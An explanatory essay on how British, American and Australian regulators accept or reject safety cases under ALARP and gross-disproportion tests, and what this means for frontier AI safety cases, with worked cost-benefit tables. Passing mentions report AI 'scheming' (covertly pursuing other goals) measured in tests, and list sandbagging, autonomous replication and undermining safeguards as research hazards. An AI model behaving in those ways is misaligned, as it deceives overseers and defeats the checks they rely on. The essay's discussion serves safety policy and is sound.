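# How regulators accept or reject safety arguments about AI risks that cannot be measured, and who can overrule them

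## What does a regulator decide when it accepts a safety argument?

In a goal-setting regime, safety law states the outcome a company must achieve and leaves the company to choose and justify the means. British law largely treats nuclear sites, offshore oil platforms and large chemical plants this way. The company (the "dutyholder") writes an argument that its plant is safe enough, and an official decides whether the argument is good enough. Some of these laws require formal acceptance of the argument before work may start or continue.

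Researchers, governments and AI developers have more recently taken up the same idea for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Their main concern is catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. There is no agreed way to measure how likely such an event is, so an official who accepts or rejects a developer's safety argument has to rely on judgement.

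### Prescriptive rules and goal-setting duties

*The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen, 1996) describes how two British disasters led to different kinds of law. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in Northumberland and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later new legislation required every seam in a mine to have at least two shafts or outlets, a rule an inspector can enforce by counting. In 1974 a badly designed modification failed at a chemical plant in Flixborough and the escaping vapour exploded. No single device would have prevented the next such accident, because the next plant would probably fail in some other way. The regulations that followed in 1984 required manufacturers using certain dangerous substances to show that they had identified their major hazards and controlled them adequately.

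Prescriptive rules remained. Hansard's *Offshore Safety* (1989) records that after fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in July 1988, the responsible minister announced that he would require emergency shut-down valves on the risers, the pipes that connect a platform to its pipelines. The Pipelines Safety Regulations 1996 contain a later version of the rule, *Requirements for emergency shut-down valves on certain major accident hazard pipelines*. A signal must hold the valve open, so that the valve closes by itself if the signal fails, and a person standing beside it must also be able to close it. Inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, could check these valves without a general theory of offshore risk. When they did so in 2006 and 2007, they found testing and record-keeping "managed relatively poorly", according to HSE's *Pipeline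 Riser emergency shut down valves*.

Even here, someone has to judge how far down the riser the valve should go. It must be as far down as is "reasonably practicable" while staying where people can inspect and test it.

Under the goal-setting duty in section 2 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, every employer must ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". That phrase largely determines what the duty requires. Roughly, the employer must keep reducing a risk until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it adds. HSE describes the Act as setting out what dutyholders must achieve, not how they should achieve it, so an inspector has no list of required measures to check the plant against. The inspector has to hear why the company stopped where it did and decide whether the reasons are good. HSE's guidance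 to its own staff leaves individual inspectors to make "professional judgements in particular circumstances".

The law does not always give a company this chance to explain itself. In a 1949 case that Cullen cites, the House of Lords held that the failure of a factory hoist proved a breach of the duty to keep it properly maintained, even if nobody could have foreseen the failure and the employer had taken every reasonable step. Under a "reasonably practicable" duty, the employer can answer the charge but must prove its answer.

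Cullen gives reasons for and against a legislature choosing the vaguer duty over specific rules. Under specific rules, people know what the law requires of them, and breaches are easier to detect and prosecute consistently. But such rules go out of date, cannot cover every contingency, and can weaken the company's own sense of responsibility. One of his examples, taken from a book hostile to American regulation, is a period when the United States had 140 regulations on wooden ladders.

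For frontier AI, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with high-level principles and probably moving towards rules as knowledge improves. Its stated assumptions include that regulators are better placed to assess whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules themselves, and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. These two assumptions are in some tension, which somewhat weakens the case for the recommendation. An agency that knows too little to write the rule must still know enough to recognise a weak argument, and the people presenting the argument will usually know the system better than the agency does. The paper accepts that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if its assumptions fail.

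### What a safety case contains

A goal-setting regime usually centres on a document called a safety case. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes a marked shift in Europe from compliance with prescriptive codes towards developers and operators making a reasoned argument that their systems are acceptably safe. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates Britain's nuclear sites, gives its inspectors a working definition of a safety case in its guide *Safety cases*. It defines one as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that justifies nuclear safety at each stage of an installation's life. ONR introduced this guide in June 2026 to replace two older ones that it considered too complex and repetitive (ONR, *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026).

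A safety case has claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "operators can shut the reactor down after any single equipment failure". Evidence consists of test results, calculations and records. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough to support the claim. Buhl and colleagues add the scope, meaning the conditions under which the case holds. They presume that a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. ONR also expects a case to identify its areas of optimism, uncertainty and weakness.

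Suppose a frontier AI developer claims that its new model gives no serious help to anyone trying to make a biological weapon. The model did badly on the developer's tests of the relevant biology, and outside specialists who spent some weeks trying to extract dangerous instructions from it obtained little. This evidence does not yet establish the claim. The tests may have left out the step at which a real attacker would get stuck, and a determined user may prompt the model more skilfully than the specialists did. Someone may also later connect the model to better tools or train it further.

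Buhl and colleagues sketch a case of this general type, which they call an inability argument because it rests on what the system cannot do. Their sketch includes a buffer for later improvements, covering a year of expected gains from better prompting and tools and a set amount of additional training. Once improvements exceed the buffer, the developer must write a new case. This is a sensible answer to one of the gaps, but the size of the buffer is a forecast that somebody has to find believable.

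Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think that much of the frontier AI work leaves out the argument connecting the evidence to the safety claim. They point to a published template that puts evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no reasoning in between. More broadly, they complain that AI researchers test a finished model, find nothing alarming and call it safe to release. They write that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

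For chemical and biological weapons, the safety argument would begin with the training data. A developer cannot remove every relevant text from such a large dataset, so it also trains the model with human feedback. Because that training is imperfect, the developer adds another safeguard, and a named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. This would give a regulator much more to examine than a set of test scores, but still less assurance than in aviation, where an engineer can often calculate how a design choice affects the chance of failure. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous AI systems.

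Accepting a case also means accepting its list of hazards. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Feakins and colleagues quote an earlier framework's definition, which refers to thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and note that such definitions can exclude lesser harms, such as the psychological effects of a model that flatters its users. They ask who decides which hazards belong in the case. In practice the company proposes the list, and a regulator that accepts the case without objecting has agreed to it.

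### Approving, challenging and requiring an audit

A government that says it will "oversee" AI models may have any of three quite different powers in mind.

The strongest form of acceptance is approval before release. The operator of a new offshore production platform must submit a safety case, and HSE must accept it before the platform can operate. If HSE has doubts, the company bears the cost of the delay. The operator remains responsible for safety after HSE accepts the case. Cullen notes that under the 1992 offshore regulations, prosecutors could charge an operator that failed to follow the procedures in its own safety case. He also warns that licensing, which is similar to acceptance, needs a licensing body that has invested heavily in expertise.

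A regulator may instead have the power to challenge a company while the activity goes on. Under the chemical plant regulations of 1984, the regulator never formally accepted a safety case, but it could demand improvements until it was satisfied with the information. The regulator then has to find the fault and press the company to fix it, and delay favours the company. How well this works for AI depends a good deal on how the developer released the model, because a developer can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall one whose files the public has downloaded.

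A regulator may also have the power to require an outside audit. The company must then let an independent examiner check its work, but this power alone does not give anyone the authority to stop a release. Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer produces the safety case, somebody reviews it, and a decision-maker then acts on it. A regulator sometimes does both the reviewing and the deciding. An audit requirement alone provides only a reviewer, so the company's board may still decide what to do about a damning report. One agency can hold all of these powers, and existing AI laws distribute them in different ways.

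### Why catastrophic AI risk has no agreed probability

Regulators usually get a probability by counting. If a new medicine might damage the liver, doctors can detect the damage with laboratory tests and count how many patients suffer it at each dose (the example comes from *Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025). Catastrophic AI risk has no such record, because no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. Misuse also involves people who adapt. If a safeguard blocks one approach they try another, so a low success rate last year is weak evidence about next year. In a RAND exercise published in 2024, teams played malicious groups planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference. The exercise could not show whether the same teams would later have settled on a deadlier weapon or found another harmful use for the model, a question Carpenter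 and colleagues raise, and newer models have long since replaced those of that time. Some of the feared failure mechanisms have appeared only in tests, and others have not appeared at all. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training method cut the rate of "scheming", or covertly pursuing other goals, from over 10% to under 1%. That is a useful measurement of behaviour under test, but nobody knows how to convert it into the chance of a catastrophe.

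A regulator can handle a disputed probability more easily than a missing one. Two toxicologists may disagree over whether a drug harms one patient in a thousand or one in five thousand, but they agree about what they are counting, and data from more patients would probably settle the question. Until then, the regulator can assume the worse figure. The economist Frank Knight described a harder situation in 1921, in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. An event has to be described before anyone can assign it a probability, and Carpenter and colleagues argue that frontier AI is harder still because nobody can list all the possible events.

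Frontier AI poses both risks whose likelihood experts dispute and risks that nobody has thought of. If a regulator asks ten specialists how likely a particular model is to help a novice produce a particular pathogen, it may well get ten different numbers, but it can compare the reasoning behind them. It cannot ask about a kind of harm that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues propose that teams write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each one. This would help by turning some unimagined harms into harms with disputed estimates, though they accept that it cannot remove the deeper ambiguity. For the harms that remain unimagined, the regulator judges whether the company searched hard enough and left a wide enough margin for what it missed.

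### Discretion and the ways to challenge it

Discretion is an official's freedom to choose between lawful decisions on the same facts. For example, the law may well allow one official to accept the biological weapons case above and another to refuse it until outsiders have tested the model for another six weeks.

A company whose safety case is refused might have two remedies. In a merits appeal, another body reconsiders the safety case and can replace the refusal with an acceptance. In judicial review, a court decides only whether the refusal was lawful: whether the official had the power to make it, followed a fair procedure, considered what the law required and reached a decision that a reasonable official could have reached. The judge cannot overturn the refusal just because they would have accepted the safety case. A company that wins in judicial review usually goes back to the same regulator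 for a new decision, and the regulator may refuse again with better reasons.

Both remedies mainly help companies whose safety arguments were rejected. If the regulator accepts a weak argument, the company will not complain, so the mistake reaches a court only if an outsider has the information, money and legal right to challenge it.

People who distrust this arrangement tend to have one of three worries. The first is that decisions are arbitrary, meaning that the official could not state and defend a reason for them. The second is that decisions are inconsistent, so equally good cases get different answers depending on who reads them. The third is regulatory capture, where the regulator serves the industry it regulates, or some other interest, instead of the public purpose set by law. These problems can occur separately. A captured regulator may be consistent because it accepts everything,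 and two honest officials with no ties to industry may still disagree about the same test results. A right of appeal for refused companies may help with the first two problems, but it does little about capture by the industry, because such a regulator seldom refuses anyone.

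## How does an inspector judge a case adequate when no number settles it?

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes the instructions it gives its inspectors, so an outsider can follow one of their decisions from start to finish. Nobody may install or operate a nuclear reactor in Great Britain without a licence from ONR. ONR has discretion over the licence conditions, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), and it attaches a standard set of 36. One requires the operator to produce an "adequate" safety case.

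ONR expects an adequate case to show that the operator has reduced risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). ALARP is the everyday name for the 1974 Act's "so far as is reasonably practicable" duty, and ONR applies the same test to both.

### Gross disproportion

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner killed when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The court said an employer must weigh the risk against the "sacrifice", in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The employer has done enough only if it can show a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant in relation to the sacrifice. Because the employer bears the burden of proof, unresolved doubt should in principle count against it.

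Neither the courts nor ONR has fixed how large a disproportion must be before it is gross. ONR admits in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) that it has no algorithm for this and judges each case separately. It starts from evidence given to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which suggested a factor of 10 for high risks. At that factor, a company must spend up to £10 to avoid £1 of expected harm.

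ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* names the witness as John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, and gives his other figures. He suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, and a factor for risks to the public of about 2 where the risk was low and about 10 where it was higher. These figures are one official's suggestions to an inquiry, and ONR accepts that there is no definitive legal guidance on the point.

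ONR describes the test as "primarily a qualitative one" and reduces it to two questions: what more could the company do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it do so? A company may cite the cost of a measure as a reason not to take it, including profit lost while the plant is shut. But it may not argue that it cannot afford the measure, because ONR holds all companies to the same standard whatever their resources.

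### From risk estimate to permission

Suppose an operator has shut down an ageing reactor to modify its emergency cooling and needs ONR's permission to restart it. The modified system has two pumps, which share one electricity supply. A modern design would have a third pump with its own supply. The operator argues in its safety case that adding a third pump is not reasonably practicable.

The inspector first classes the risk as unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable, using the tolerability of risk framework that ONR inherited from HSE. A broadly acceptable risk is comparable to those most people take when they cross a road or board an airliner. People put up with a tolerable risk for some benefit, on the understanding that somebody is controlling it and will reduce it further when possible.

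ONR marks the boundaries between these regions with nine pairs of numbers. For one person's risk of dying from a radiation accident at the site, the upper boundary is 1 in 10,000 a year and the lower is 1 in a million. For accidents that would kill 100 or more people, the boundaries are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. If the operator estimates that the most exposed neighbour's risk of being killed is 1 in 200,000 a year, the reactor falls in the tolerable region, as most nuclear activities do.

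A few of these numbers are legal limits on radiation dose, but ONR treats the rest as non-mandatory policy guidance for its inspectors. The duty to reduce risk applies in all three regions, so a plant in the bottom region may be breaking the law because its operator has ignored a cheap improvement, while a plant in the top region may be complying because nothing more is practicable. Inspectors use the numbers mainly to decide where to spend their time. If a plant's risk is above the upper boundary, ONR considers shutting it down. It allows operation to continue only if the operator has no practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term and has a clear plan to reduce it later. Some old waste stores are in this position because a building full of radioactive waste cannot simply be shut down.

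For a reactor in the tolerable region, the inspector turns to relevant good practice, ONR's term for standards of risk control that it has recognised as satisfying the law in a given kind of case. ONR does not normally hold a company to best practice, which goes beyond the law. Approved codes of practice carry the most weight because they have a special legal status. Regulators' published guidance comes next, then the standards of other bodies, and finally the unwritten habits of an industry. When a well-established practice covers an everyday hazard, a company that follows it generally does not have to compare costs and benefits. For an older plant, the inspector compares the plant with the standard for a new design and asks the operator to justify each gap, so the operator in the example has to explain the missing third pump.

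Relevant good practice gives ONR a good deal of influence, even though no statute mentions it and a company may use another method if it can show an equivalent result. ONR writes much of the guidance that counts as good practice, and its opinion of what was practicable is likely to persuade a court. But ONR warns that good practice helps less in novel or unusual circumstances, where it is usually only the start of a more detailed argument.

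The inspector then asks what more the operator could do. ONR expects the operator to start with the safest option and work down, considering partial measures too. Until June 2026 its inspectors worked from ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), which required a case to document every option considered and justify any that were discarded. Here the options might include the third pump, a second electricity supply for one of the existing pumps, and a portable generator that the operator could have on site within weeks. ONR accepts that a modest improvement made quickly can be safer overall than a larger one that takes years. The operator might also argue that the reactor will close soon. ONR may accept this if the closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically no more than ten years away.

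An inspector can do much of the assessment without a reliable probability. If the operator has overlooked a portable generator, the case is weak whether the chance of an accident is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million.

The operator's conclusion must also hold despite the uncertainty in its figures. ONR expects the case to rest on several independent lines of argument, so that it does not fail if one of them does, and to use cautious assumptions where knowledge is poor. But caution can reduce safety. If an analyst assumes that a severe accident will always destroy the reactor building, a filter that would trap radioactive material inside the building looks worthless, which gives the operator a reason not to fit it. For severe accidents, ONR therefore thinks that a realistic estimate can lead to a safer outcome. Realistic estimates, though, can miss what engineers call a cliff edge, where a small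 change in an assumption produces a much worse result. For instance, a flood wall may work until the water is a few centimetres higher than forecast. Analysts look for cliff edges by varying the assumptions and recalculating.

Finally, the inspector decides whether the operator has reduced the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). If so, or if the shortfall is negligible, ONR grants permission. If not, ONR considers two more sets of factors before deciding what to do.

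Dutyholder factors are facts about the company, such as its inspection record, earlier incidents and whether it is avoiding legal requirements to save money. They can only make ONR's response tougher, so a good record does not excuse a shortfall. Strategic factors lie outside the company's control and include the protection of vulnerable groups and the effect of the decision on other sites. For example, if ONR stopped one site from accepting waste, the waste might have to stay in a more dangerous building elsewhere.

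ONR may therefore grant permission even though the company has not met the legal test. It may also grant permission when the gap is small enough that refusal would be disproportionate, and then work with the company to close it. In the example, ONR might decide that the third pump is reasonably practicable but let the reactor restart with the portable generator while the company builds the pump.

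ONR judges ALARP first, separately from any wider arguments, because the 1974 Act concerns only what the company can control. Companies have tried to bring wider arguments into their safety cases under names such as "holistic ALARP" and "programme ALARP", and ONR objects that this confuses matters. The permission would look the same whether the operator had complied with the law or ONR had found that it had not and let it proceed for other reasons, but ONR records the two judgements separately, so a later reader can tell which happened.

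It is less clear what counts as a strategic factor. ONR says it does not weigh national security or "keeping the lights on", because it has neither the legal authority nor the knowledge. Yet it counts relevant government policy as a strategic factor. A government's wish to build nuclear power stations faster could plausibly be either a factor ONR considers or one it excludes.

### What the inspector reads and checks

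A safety case for a nuclear site may run to many volumes of reports and calculations, and an inspector seldom reads all of it. Dallas (2022), an ONR principal inspector, advises colleagues in *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* to work out what they would expect to find before reading much of the submission. Inspectors who read first tend to follow the company's reasoning and may not notice what it left out. Dallas thinks omissions are often the most serious failings, and inspectors can find them by checking the submission against a list of expectations they prepared beforehand.

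The inspector then reviews the main claims broadly and samples the details, mostly where the subject is important, new or uncertain. Dallas particularly recommends a "deep thin slice", in which the inspector picks a narrow topic and follows it through several layers of references to the original evidence. For the reactor in the example, the inspector might take the claim that either pump can cool the core alone, find the calculation behind it, and then the test results behind the calculation. If the calculation assumes a flow rate that nobody has measured, the company probably has similar gaps elsewhere.

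The inspector should also visit the plant, because it may differ from its description, or staff may not follow the procedures on which the safety case relies. Three or four samples are generally enough, and the inspector should normally choose them, so that the company cannot offer its best examples. When time is short, Dallas wants inspectors to examine fewer samples to the same depth. An inspector who finds a weakness should examine more samples, because the weakness is "most unlikely to be an isolated case".

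Companies sometimes support a claim only with a spoken assurance in a meeting. If the claim is central to the case, the inspector should insist on evidence. Otherwise the inspector may accept the assurance in some cases, such as when it is a plain matter of fact or when the speaker is competent and authorised to give it. The record should name the speaker, partly so that they remain aware that they have taken formal responsibility for the statement.

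Dallas also warns inspectors about pressure on their own judgement. A company's deadline may affect which case ONR reviews first but should not affect how thorough the review is. Inspectors may advise a company that is struggling to address a concern, as long as the company remains responsible for the solution. Outside contractors may supply technical analysis, but they cannot make the regulatory decision.

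Dallas writes that to judge a case, the inspector must have "a clear and independent image of what adequacy means" and recognise when the case matches it. When the answer is contentious, the inspector can consult specialist colleagues or ONR's ALARP working group. The inspector's report must state explicitly how far the case meets relevant good practice, and a general remark that it meets the intent of ONR's principles is not enough. The report goes through internal peer review, and managers with delegated authority approve the decision. ONR also has a procedure for disagreements between inspectors.

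The inspector gives a formal submission a green, amber or red rating:

| Rating | Typical findings | Effect on permission |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Good practice generally met, with minor shortfalls at most | Recommend granting it |
| Amber | A significant shortfall against good practice, or a significant or systematic failure in the quality of the case | Consider withholding it |
| Red | A major failure to meet standards necessary for safety or security | Withhold it; direct a shutdown if the case was meant to justify continued operation |

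The rating applies to the case as the company first formally submitted it, so the company gets no credit for improvements that ONR had to ask for. This makes it harder for a company to submit a poor draft and let the regulator finish the work. But the boundaries between the colours depend on the words "minor", "significant" and "major", and applying those words takes judgement. The procedure lets others see and challenge the inspector's reasoning, but a second inspector might still choose a different colour.

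Dallas judges a finished assessment by whether a reasonable, suitably qualified person could have made it using the discretion the law allows. An inspector may have to defend it in judicial review, or years later at an inquiry after an accident.

### A cost-benefit calculation that changes its answer

ONR regards most ALARP judgements as qualitative but accepts cost-benefit analysis as supporting evidence. The result of such an analysis can depend heavily on the probability, as an invented case shows.

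Suppose that a £50m measure would completely remove the risk of an accident that would kill 1,000 people. The plant will run for another 10 years, each death avoided is worth £2m, and the disproportion factor is 10. If the yearly probability of the accident is *p*, the expected harm over the 10 years is

*p* × 10 × 1,000 × £2m = *p* × £20bn.

Multiplying by the disproportion factor gives the most the company must spend, *p* × £200bn. If the yearly probability *p* is 1 in 1,000, the limit is £200m, so the law requires the £50m measure. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the limit is £20m and the company may refuse. The threshold is 1 in 4,000, where the limit equals the measure's £50m cost.

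| Yearly probability | Expected deaths over 10 years | Value of harm avoided | Most the company must spend | Is the £50m measure required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | £20m | £200m | Yes |
| 1 in 4,000 | 2.5 | £5m | £50m | Borderline |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | £2m | £20m | No |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | £0.2m | £2m | No |

Two honest experts who disagree by a factor of ten can therefore give opposite answers to the legal question. The choice of disproportion factor matters almost as much. With Locke's figure of 2 for low public risks, the threshold is 1 in 800, so the measure is no longer required even at 1 in 1,000. ONR also generally wants the calculation to include clean-up costs and economic damage beyond the site, which would make the measure required at lower probabilities.

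On a real nuclear site the calculation would not be final. ONR's upper boundary for accidents that kill 100 or more people is 1 in 100,000 a year, so an accident with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year would be ten times too likely. ONR does not let a company use cost-benefit analysis to justify a risk in this unacceptable region, where it requires a "very high" degree of disproportion. Any disproportion factor above 25 would make the £50m measure compulsory at 1 in 10,000. The inspector would reach this result by changing the factor, without any new information about the accident.

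Estimates of the probability that a frontier AI model will cause a catastrophe could easily differ by more than a factor of ten. If they fall on both sides of the threshold, calculation alone cannot settle the case, and the inspector has to decide how much to believe each estimate. In the example, suppose the true probability is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. An inspector who averages the two, weighted by how likely each seems, will require the measure if the higher figure has more than a one-in-six chance of being right. Someone then has to defend a view on whether the chance is that high, which is again a judgement about how much to believe each estimate.

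A wide range of estimates does not always cause this difficulty. If the measure cost £50,000, the threshold would fall to 1 in 4 million, and experts who disagreed by a factor of a thousand might all agree that the company should pay. Uncertainty therefore causes the most difficulty when a measure is expensive. For an AI developer, expensive measures might include delaying a release by several months or abandoning it.

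The burden of proof in *Edwards* gives the inspector another way to decide. A company that cannot show that the probability is below 1 in 4,000 has not shown gross disproportion, so it must install the measure. This is reasonable for a nuclear plant, where engineers can usually put an upper bound on the probability, but it is harder to apply to AI. If nobody can set an upper bound and the possible harm is enormous, the same reasoning would justify almost any precaution, including never releasing the model. The inspector would then need some other reason to stop demanding precautions. British law partly limits the duty, because ONR expects companies to assess only risks that are reasonably foreseeable and within their control or influence. This keeps the duty manageable but excludes harms that nobody has imagined.

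### Security, where the threat is a person

ONR does not use its numerical framework for security decisions because it regards the actions of an "intelligent adversary" as "not amenable to numerical risk estimation" in the way that many safety problems are. A person who plans to steal nuclear material or sabotage a plant chooses the target and the method, and can change the plan after learning what the guards do. For example, a saboteur might well disable a pump on the night when its backup is out of service, whereas an ordinary pump failure is not deliberately timed.

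ONR instead judges security qualitatively. Its inspectors start from the government's current assessment of the threats. They consider how attractive and vulnerable each target is, what material it contains, and what harm a successful attack would cause. They then judge whether the company's security plan achieves defined outcomes, expecting more where more is at stake. Inspectors check security in largely the same way as safety, and Dallas recommends deep thin slices for security plans too. He notes that the industry has not developed good practice guidance for these plans, so the inspector should ask the company to show how its evidence supports its claims.

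This spares the inspector from inventing a yearly probability of attack, but someone still has to judge what the attackers can do. That judgement comes mostly from the government, which has intelligence that neither ONR nor the company could gather. If the government underestimates the attackers, a plan may fail even though the inspector correctly found that it met its defined outcomes. Deliberate misuse of frontier AI raises the same problem, so a regulator that copied ONR's method would need a comparable source for its threat assessment.

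### What the 2026 draft changes

ONR is rewriting its Safety Assessment Principles, the main reference its inspectors use to assess safety cases. The consultation closed on 18 September 2026, and ONR expects to publish the final version in December (ONR, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026).

In its consultation document, ONR (2026) proposes to call its numerical targets "risk indicators". The lower boundary, now called the Basic Safety Objective, would become the Regulatory Focus Level. The new name is meant to discourage companies from treating the figure as their own target. Inspectors would check that a company's risk estimate was credible and would not seek further improvements if the estimate was below that level.

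Some of the figures would also become less strict. The lower boundary would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year for a member of the public exposed to radiation from a site in normal operation, and from 0.1 to 0.5 for an employee on the site who does not work with radiation. This would widen the range of doses at which ONR does not normally press a company to fulfil its legal duty, though the duty would still apply. The boundaries for accidents that kill 100 or more people would stay the same.

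ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026) allows inspectors to concentrate on the hazard when it is high or when knowledge of the risk is uncertain, which means asking how much harm is possible before asking how likely it is. The company's demonstration of safety should also be more rigorous in these circumstances. This is a sensible rule for an inspector who distrusts the probabilities, but it does not specify how rigorous the demonstration must be. Under the draft, a company that uses AI to write its safety case should also check that the AI-generated material is fit for its purpose and tell the reader when AI has substantially influenced the content or analysis.

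The government may make a larger change. In 2025 the Prime Minister asked the independent Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by John Fingleton, to review nuclear regulation. Its report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, puts risk aversion first among the causes of high cost and delay. It recommends that the government, not individual regulators, define what level of risk is tolerable, and that new regulations replace the gross disproportion test with a test of what is "proportionate". *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, connects this proposal with a judicial complaint that the gross disproportion test is an "unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute.

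The taskforce also proposed that ministers issue statutory directions to ONR on how to interpret ALARP. Such directions would let ministers influence a whole class of decisions without overruling any individual decision.

The Prime Minister accepted all the recommendations in principle, and the government published guidance with nine principles on applying ALARP and a related environmental test, according to Burges Salmon's *Unlocking the future*. The government expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027 (Treasury statement, quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*). ONR intends to update its risk framework again after a government expert panel reports on tolerability.

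The wording could matter a good deal. If "proportionate" meant that a company need spend no more than the harm is worth, the disproportion factor in the worked example would fall from 10 to 1. The company would then have to pay for the £50m measure only if the yearly probability were above 1 in 400, so it could refuse at 1 in 1,000. The taskforce's version does not necessarily go that far, because it calls for a "multi-faceted consideration of the level of risk". An inspector would still have to decide what counted as proportionate.

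### The American and Australian tests

In the United States, two of the standards for licensing a nuclear reactor are worded without numbers. The Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to find that a reactor will provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety. The NRC's regulations for operating licences require "reasonable assurance" that the operator can run the plant without endangering the public.

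The American test differs from the British one mainly in how it treats cost. A British inspector considers cost from the start, as part of deciding what is reasonably practicable. An American operator must provide adequate protection whatever it costs, but once a plant does so, the NRC must generally show that any further requirement would bring a substantial safety benefit that justifies the expense. The British company therefore has to justify not doing more, while the American regulator has to justify requiring anything above the minimum. This difference may decide the outcome when nobody knows the probability of an accident.

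Australia's offshore energy regulator, NOPSEMA, applies a third test to the environment plans that companies must submit before they drill. It must accept a plan if it is "reasonably satisfied" that the plan meets the legal criteria, one of which is that the company will reduce environmental risks to ALARP. The test therefore combines a British standard with an explicit reference to what the regulator believes. Two reasonable officials could reach different conclusions about the same plan, but an official who is satisfied cannot withhold acceptance for reasons outside the criteria.

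## What can a reviewer of frontier AI rely on in place of a measured risk?

An inspector who distrusts a nuclear operator's probabilities can still compare the plant with relevant good practice and with older plants of similar design. A reviewer of frontier AI has little of either to use for comparison. In September 2026, OpenAI published what it called best practices for training its models and said it expected them to evolve, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Past models are an uncertain guide because a new one may behave in ways its predecessors did not.

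### How far a reviewer can check the answer

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, sort safety decisions by "epistemic access", meaning whether the system exists and whether anyone can observe and test it in time to inform the decision. They describe four situations.

| Situation | Available evidence | What a reviewer can check |
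|---|---|---|
| The system exists and people can test it directly | Measurements of the system itself | Whether the answer is right, within a stated tolerance |
| The system exists, but nobody can test it exhaustively | Tests under some conditions, and experience with similar systems | Part of the answer, with the remaining doubt stated openly |
| The system does not exist yet but is of a known kind | Earlier systems, tests of components, mature theory | Whether the argument is reasonable, given precedent and theory |
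| Nothing of the kind has ever existed | Analogy, history, theoretical argument | Only the quality of the reasoning and of the process by which experts came to agree |

Regulators often decide whether to license systems that nobody has built. Suppose a company wants to build a reactor with a new type of cooling valve. The regulator cannot test the reactor, but it can ask how earlier reactors with similar cooling performed, whether the valve worked on a test rig, and whether established physics predicts how the valve and the cooling system will behave together. The company's safety argument is reasonable against precedent if such evidence supports each step from the old reactors to the new one, and if the company explains every departure from past designs. The regulator then knows that the argument is about as good as earlier ones that turned out well, though it still does not know that the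 reactor is safe.

A reviewer can test a finished AI model, but not with every prompt and tool, so testing gives only part of the answer. For a model that has not been trained yet, the reviewer would have to judge what is reasonable from precedent. Precedent is a weaker guide for AI because, although there are earlier models, there is no mature theory of how a model's behaviour changes with more training, so it is hard to know which differences from the last model matter. If the next model is different enough, the reviewer may have only analogy and expert opinion to rely on. Barrett and colleagues say this is the case for artificial superintelligence.

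They recommend designing the decision so that it produces better evidence, such as by deploying gradually. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026. It held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, while it trained and tested at a smaller scale. The smaller runs gave it direct evidence, though not about the larger run it had to decide on.

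Barrett and colleagues tried their method on an invented robotics company and on the argument of a book predicting human extinction from superintelligence, but not on a real decision-maker. The method helps a reviewer decide what kind of evidence to ask for, but not how much evidence is enough.

### Capability thresholds

A developer can set a threshold for what a model can do and require safeguards for any model that crosses it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have the safeguards in place during development too. OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework remained the foundation of its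 approach.

A threshold has the advantage that an outsider with access to the model can repeat the test. But crossing the threshold only shows that safeguards are needed, and someone still has to judge whether they sufficiently minimise the risk.

Thresholds also work best for hazards we already know how to test for. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is measurable, among other criteria. In 2025 the capabilities that qualified were in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI listed others that did not qualify for further research, including sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), autonomous replication and undermining safeguards. The hazards in this second group are among those for which a reviewer most needs a substitute for measurement.

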